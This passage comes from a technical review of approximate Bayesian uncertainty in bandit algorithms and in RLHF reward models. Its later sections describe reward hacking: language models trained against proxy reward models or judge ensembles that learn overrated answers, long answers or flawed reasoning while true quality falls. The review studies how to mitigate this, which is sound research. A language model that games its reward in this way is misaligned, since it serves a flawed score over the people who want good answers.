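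| Neural network, alpha-divergence | 44.3–47.0 |

In the linear models, the mean-field variances did almost no harm. In a separate simulation with 20 arms, the mean-field variances gave lower regret than the exact posterior, while the forward-KL version explored too much in too many dimensions at once. Exact Thompson sampling does not minimise regret in every problem, so a somewhat narrow q can improve on it.

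Among the neural networks, the variational ones did worse than networks with no uncertainty estimates. On the Covertype data, for example, the untuned variational network had 58% of the regret of random choice, compared with 28% for the network that always followed its best estimate. Overconfidence may not be the reason. Riquelme and colleagues point out that these methods learn their predictions and uncertainties together and converge slowly, while a bandit agent has to act before training has finished. Longer training proved essential for the variational networks. The alpha-divergence networks, which should be less prone to overconfidence, ranked even lower.

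The wheel bandit tests exploration more directly. Contexts are random points in a disc of radius 1. Within a distance δ of the centre, a safe arm gives an average reward of 1.2 and four other arms give 1.0. Beyond δ, one of those four gives 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. With δ = 0.99, only 2% of contexts offer the large reward.

The usual procedure starts by trying every arm three times, whatever the context. With δ = 0.99, the chance that any of these trials finds a reward of 50 is about 6%. After that, an overconfident agent will judge four arms to be slightly worse than the safe one and may never try them again. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) still uses this benchmark, with the same three initial trials per arm.

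In later comparisons, too, methods that explore better in theory did not reliably help neural networks. Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, tested a bonus that makes the posterior favour models that predict high rewards. They sampled from the posterior with MCMC and tested no variational methods. In a linear problem with 20 coefficients, a bonus of 0.1 changed the average regret from 63 to 51, which is within the variation between runs, but a bonus of 1 raised it to 613.

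On six tasks with neural networks, the bonus mostly made performance worse. ε-greedy, which follows the network's best estimate but occasionally picks an arm at random, had the lowest regret on three of them. Anand and Liaw suggest that the noise in training such networks already produces a lot of exploration. In the linear problem, however, ε-greedy had a regret of about 19,900, compared with 115 for standard Thompson sampling, which explores by sampling from a posterior.

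Recent theory accounts for approximation error separately. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists a variational method among those developed to keep regret competitive, and warns that uncontrolled approximation errors can lead to too much or too little exploration. In *PFN-TS*, Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026) take their posterior from a network pretrained to imitate Bayesian prediction. Their regret bound equals the regret of exact sampling under the network's implicit prior plus terms for the approximation error. The bound guarantees learning only if those terms grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

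### When one trial can do irreversible harm

Forced exploration is acceptable when a bad trial loses only one round's reward, as with a poorly chosen advertisement, but not when a single trial can kill a patient or destroy a plant. With 50 arms, 3,000 rounds and an exploration rate of 50/t, the agent has a 99.4% chance of picking any given arm at random at least once. If one of the arms is fatal, the agent will almost certainly try it. Lowering the rate does not prevent this in the long run, because the theorem requires the exploration probabilities to sum to infinity.

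Regret is also the wrong measure in such cases, because it adds up losses over rounds on the assumption that there will always be another round. Even exact Thompson sampling relies on this assumption, because it picks an arm according to how likely the arm is to be best and ignores how bad it might otherwise be. Given a choice between doing nothing and the risky action from the two-peak example, an exact Thompson sampler takes the risky action on the first round with probability 90%, despite its negative expected payoff. That is reasonable if the agent can lose 20 once, learn from it and play another thousand rounds, but an agent with only one round should do nothing.

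Widening the posterior explores more selectively than picking arms at random, because the extra trials go mostly to arms that might be best. In *Stable Thompson Sampling*, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) inflate the posterior variance by a logarithmic factor to get valid confidence intervals, and prove that this raises regret by only a logarithmic factor. But an agent with a wider posterior still tries dangerous arms.

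An agent facing irreversible harm has to exclude the dangerous arms before it explores the rest. If it uses an overconfident q to decide which arms are safe, it can mistake a dangerous arm for a safe one, as happened under the risk limit in the two-bet example. It therefore has to exclude arms using evidence that does not depend on q, such as a physical limit on the dose or trials at a scale too small to do lasting damage.

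## Reward models for language models

A bandit agent receives a real reward after every action, whereas a language model in training often receives a score from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how much people would like each answer. A search for high scores can find answers that the reward model overrates, and the error may never be corrected. An approximate posterior over the reward model's parameters could steer the search away from such answers, but only if its variance is large where the scores are wrong.

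### From comparisons to a search

To collect training data, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry model converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / ( 1 + exp[ r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) ] )

An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95%. Ordinary training finds the single set of parameters that makes the recorded choices most probable, so it provides no measure of uncertainty.

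Developers commonly search with these scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the program changes the language model itself to maximise

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the original model's distribution over answers and π is the new one. This KL divergence compares distributions over answers, not beliefs about parameters. The best π multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the total to one. If the reward model overrates an answer by β, that answer becomes about 2.7 times too likely relative to answers with correct scores.

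The same divergence measures how strongly a search optimizes. For best-of-n sampling, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 5.0 nats for 405 answers and 8.4 nats for 12,500.

Both searches are subject to the optimizer's curse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It chose the winners in the comparisons that trained the proxy reward models, and it later scored the answers that the searches found. As the search went further, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the search was still pushing the proxy score up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

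R(d) = d (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π‖π₀)

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and of its data set. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. The whole gain has therefore gone once the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The same paper found that the curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgments. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of comparison data, so developers can't use the curve to calculate how many more comparisons would postpone the decline.

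### Penalising uncertain scores

A posterior over the reward model's parameters gives each answer a distribution of scores, with mean μ and variance σ². Using only the mean may make no difference to training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a Gaussian posterior over the reward model's last layer, centered on the trained parameters. Averaging over this posterior gives the language model the same update as using the trained parameters alone. The variance affects the update only if the developer adds a rule that uses it.

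Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a rule by imagining an adversary who may replace the posterior p over an answer's score with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β KL(Q‖p). The worst case is a score of

−β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

which equals μ − σ²/(2β) when p is Gaussian. As β grows, the adversary can change less and the score approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score that the posterior allows. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian rule without an adversary, and there the sign is reversed, so that uncertainty raises the score. The penalty is therefore a cautious choice by the developer and does not follow from having a posterior.

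Under this penalty, understating an answer's variance can make the language model favour that answer, as an invented example shows. Let β be 0.5, and let the original model be equally likely to write answer A or answer B. A has a mean score of 2 and a variance of 0.1, so its penalised score is 1.9. B has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2, so its penalised score is 0.5. After training, the language model should write B about one sixteenth as often as A. If q gives B a variance of only 0.2, B's penalised score is 2.3, and the model writes B more than twice as often as A.

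Leaving out a peak has a larger effect. Suppose the exact posterior gives an answer a score of 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. With β = 0.1, the adversarial score is −0.84. A q that covers only the larger peak gives a score of 1. The Gaussian formula with the correct mean and variance errs in the other direction and gives −2.6, which is below the lowest possible score of −1.

### Laplace approximations and ensembles

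*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian using the curvature at a peak of the posterior, whereas variational inference minimises a KL divergence. Results for one method therefore apply to the other only by analogy. However, if the exact posterior is Gaussian, a Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix gives the same variances as mean-field variational inference.

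In an early test of a Laplace penalty, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters on comparisons labelled by a gold model with 7 billion. They used LoRA, which freezes a network's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The Laplace approximation gave a covariance Σ for these corrections, and the variance of an answer's score was then

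Λ(x, y) = g′Σg

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the corrections. They subtracted a multiple of either Λ or its square root from each score.

A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In best-of-n sampling without a penalty, the gold score began to fall at large n. Yang and colleagues call the benefits of the penalty considerable, though they show the gains in graphs rather than giving numbers. Ensembles of proxies also clearly beat a single proxy, and adding a Laplace penalty improved them further. The researchers conclude that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

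The combined method adds its own source of overconfidence by treating the ensemble members' errors as independent, even though the members learned from the same comparisons and some of their errors will coincide. If five members have equal variances, the method gives their average one fifth of the variance of a single member.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had already studied the effect of such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using both reinforcement learning and reranking of finished answers. Optimising against one reward model did not improve the score from another trained on the same data, which suggests that the comparisons left much of the reward undetermined. Ensembles reduced the problem, and they worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some reward hacking remained even with the more varied ensembles,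 because all the members made similar errors.

Penalizing disagreement among reward models may not help when most of their error is shared. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 equally good answers and five reward models score them. Each reward model's errors are normal with a variance of 1, and 80% of that variance is common to all five. The answer with the highest average score is then overrated by 2.97 points, compared with 3.24 for a single reward model and 1.45 for five with independent errors. Estimating each model's error variance from their disagreement would give 0.2 instead of 1. The disagreement is also unrelated to the error in the average score, so the penalty is no larger on average for the highest-scoring answer than for the others.

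Small ensembles also give poor estimates of disagreement. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. The search can exploit this error too. If the true variance is the same for every answer, the lowest estimate among 1,000 answers will average about 2% of the true value.

The failure also appears when performance is measured against correct answers instead of a gold model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve the GSM8K mathematics problems, using several other models to judge its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' combined reward kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most judges rewarded. This experiment had no variance penalty, but such a penalty would be close to zero where nearly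 all the judges agree.

### Variational posteriors in reward models

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, come closest to testing a variational posterior under heavy search. Their model, BNRM, computes an answer's score as

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where the θ's measure how strongly the answer shows each of K features, and the Φ's are weights that all answers share. None of these quantities can be negative, and the priors push most of them towards zero. The variational family treats them as independent and gives each a Weibull distribution, which covers positive numbers only.

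BNRM was tested in best-of-n searches over up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with another reward model as the gold standard. In searches with the Gemma-2 2B model, the answers BNRM chose had the highest gold scores. The answers an ordinary reward model chose had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores.

In reinforcement learning, the gains were less consistent. Across the eight benchmarks in the paper's table, training raised the language model's average score by 7.5 points in one case and 0.2 in the other. The paper reports gains of 12.2 and 6.6, but its averages for the original models don't match the individual results. Most of the 7.5 points come from two benchmarks. In a blind test with 50 pairs of answers, human experts preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31% of the time.

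BNRM's success provides little evidence about variational uncertainty, because the search used only the score and had no penalty for variance. The priors may account for the improvement. The fit also departs from an ordinary ELBO. The paper's algorithm averages the log-likelihood over comparisons. With 40,000 comparisons, the standard objective would then give the KL term for the θ's a weight of 1 and the term for the Φ's a weight of 1/40,000. Duan and colleagues use 1/100,000 for both, which is near the standard weight for the Φ's but far too small for the θ's, whose distributions can become very narrow with almost no penalty. The rest of the network has no posterior.

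Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, place the variational posterior elsewhere. Their reward model reads N example comparisons along with each new pair of answers, and outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that the first answer is better. They prove that the concentration of this distribution, which measures confidence, is best at

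τ* = α₀ + β₀ + N/λ

where α₀ and β₀ describe the prior and λ is the weight of the KL term. With a uniform prior, λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the optimum is 82 for every pair, however unfamiliar the answers. A real network cannot set the value separately for each pair, so its confidence may still vary, but the objective gives it no direct reason to be lower for strange answers.

For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues multiply each answer's estimated utility by a positive measure of confidence. An answer with negative utility therefore scores higher when the model is less confident about it, whereas a penalty for uncertainty would lower its score. A language model trained on these scores solved 53.8% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 51.4% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The two reward models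 also started from different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variational objective.

| Experiment | Approximation | Uncertainty on the answers reached | Errors that members share | Comparison with a better posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Laplace | Yes, the penalty grew with n | Not examined | None |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Ensembles | Yes, members scored optimised answers | Some hacking survived | None |
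| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | Several judges, no penalty | Judges scored the answers, but no variance reported | Reward rose as accuracy fell | None |
| Duan and colleagues | Variational | Not reported | No penalty to test | None |
| Hong and colleagues | Variational, for a preference probability | Only as a factor in the score | No penalty to test | None |

Other recent work compares uncertainty estimates on existing data sets. *RewardUQ* (2026) ranks several methods on the RewardBench test set, including a linear last layer with a Laplace posterior. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) includes Monte Carlo dropout, which is related to variational inference. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes. Neither dropout nor ensembles performed consistently across that paper's data sets and measures. As with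 the misleading held-out tests in linear regression, a good result on such data would not show that the variance is right for answers found by a long search.

Two methods do measure uncertainty during the search, but without a posterior over parameters. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains the network to predict a distribution of scores for each answer and calculates a penalty for the answers that the language model is currently writing. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises an answer whose internal features h lie far from those of the fine-tuned model's usual answers. Its measure of distance is

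√( h′C⁻¹h )

where C describes how those usual features vary. The standard deviation of a score from a linear last layer has the same form, with the posterior precision in place of C. Because the penalty depends on distance rather than disagreement, it can apply even to an answer that every member of an ensemble overrates.

### Errors that an exact posterior would share

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as a problem of deciding with a misspecified model. Better inference would not solve that problem, because even an exact posterior can overrate the chosen answer on average when the model is wrong. The proof given for the optimizer's curse attributes all expected disappointment to inference errors, but it assumes that the prior and likelihood are correct.

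A bias towards long answers is probably one that exact inference would not remove. On a test set whose worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, Duan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.488 between an ordinary reward model's scores and the length of the answers. If the people who made the comparisons tended to favour long answers, more data would make the exact posterior more confident that length is good, so the variance would shrink, and the penalty with it. BNRM reduced the correlation to 0.123, apparently because its priors suppress such features, which changes the model and not the quality of the inference.

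Missing comparisons are a different problem from biased ones. If the data contain no answers full of repeated phrases, an exact posterior under a suitable model should be very uncertain about them, and the penalty would make the search less likely to choose them. Yang and colleagues show an answer of this kind, a list of things that companies should "ensure", which scored 7.1 under the proxy and −0.9 under the gold model. A mean-field posterior could make such errors worse by understating the variance. But their experiment cannot separate the effect of understated variance from that of misspecification, since a network with 70 million parameters is unlikely to reproduce one with 7 billion exactly.

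### An experiment to isolate the approximation

There appears to be no published experiment that fits a mean-field posterior to a reward model, searches hard against a variance penalty, and compares the outcome with that from a more accurate posterior. For whole language models, the obstacle is computation. *C-LoRA* (2025) describes BLoB, which fits a mean-field Gaussian to one of the two matrices in each LoRA correction, but calls MCMC over millions of such weights too computationally demanding.

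A smaller version looks feasible. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) freezes the language model and uses a Laplace approximation for the posterior over a last layer of about 512 parameters, to choose which comparisons to request from people. If that layer is linear, the Bradley–Terry model becomes a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak, and a long HMC run should approximate it closely.

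Researchers could draw a "true" last layer from the prior and use it to generate the comparisons, which removes misspecification. They would fit the same data with HMC, a mean-field Gaussian and a full-covariance Gaussian, using the same penalty for all three. They would run best-of-n searches over up to 12,500 answers, as Yang and colleagues did, and record each chosen answer's true reward, its variance under the fitted posterior and its variance under HMC. Over many draws of the true layer, the expected disappointment under HMC should be close to zero, so any systematic disappointment under the other two would be due to inference error.

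The formula from linear regression gives a rough prediction. Suppose there are 40,000 comparisons, the feature differences have an average squared length of 1, and each comparison adds a precision of 0.2 times that squared length. The data then supply a precision of about 15.6 per parameter. With a prior precision of 1 and equal mean-field variances, q would understate the variance in an off-data direction about 17-fold. This would matter only if some of the 12,500 answers lie far in such a direction and have high mean scores.

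The researchers should also repeat the search, tuning the penalty separately for each posterior. A larger penalty, like a single temperature in linear regression, would not correct a variance that is about right for ordinary answers but 17 times too small for strange ones. If tuning still made the mean-field results as good as those of HMC, developers could deal with the problem by adjusting one number. Repeating the experiment with human comparisons would then show how much overoptimisation remains under HMC, where the approximation can no longer be the main cause.
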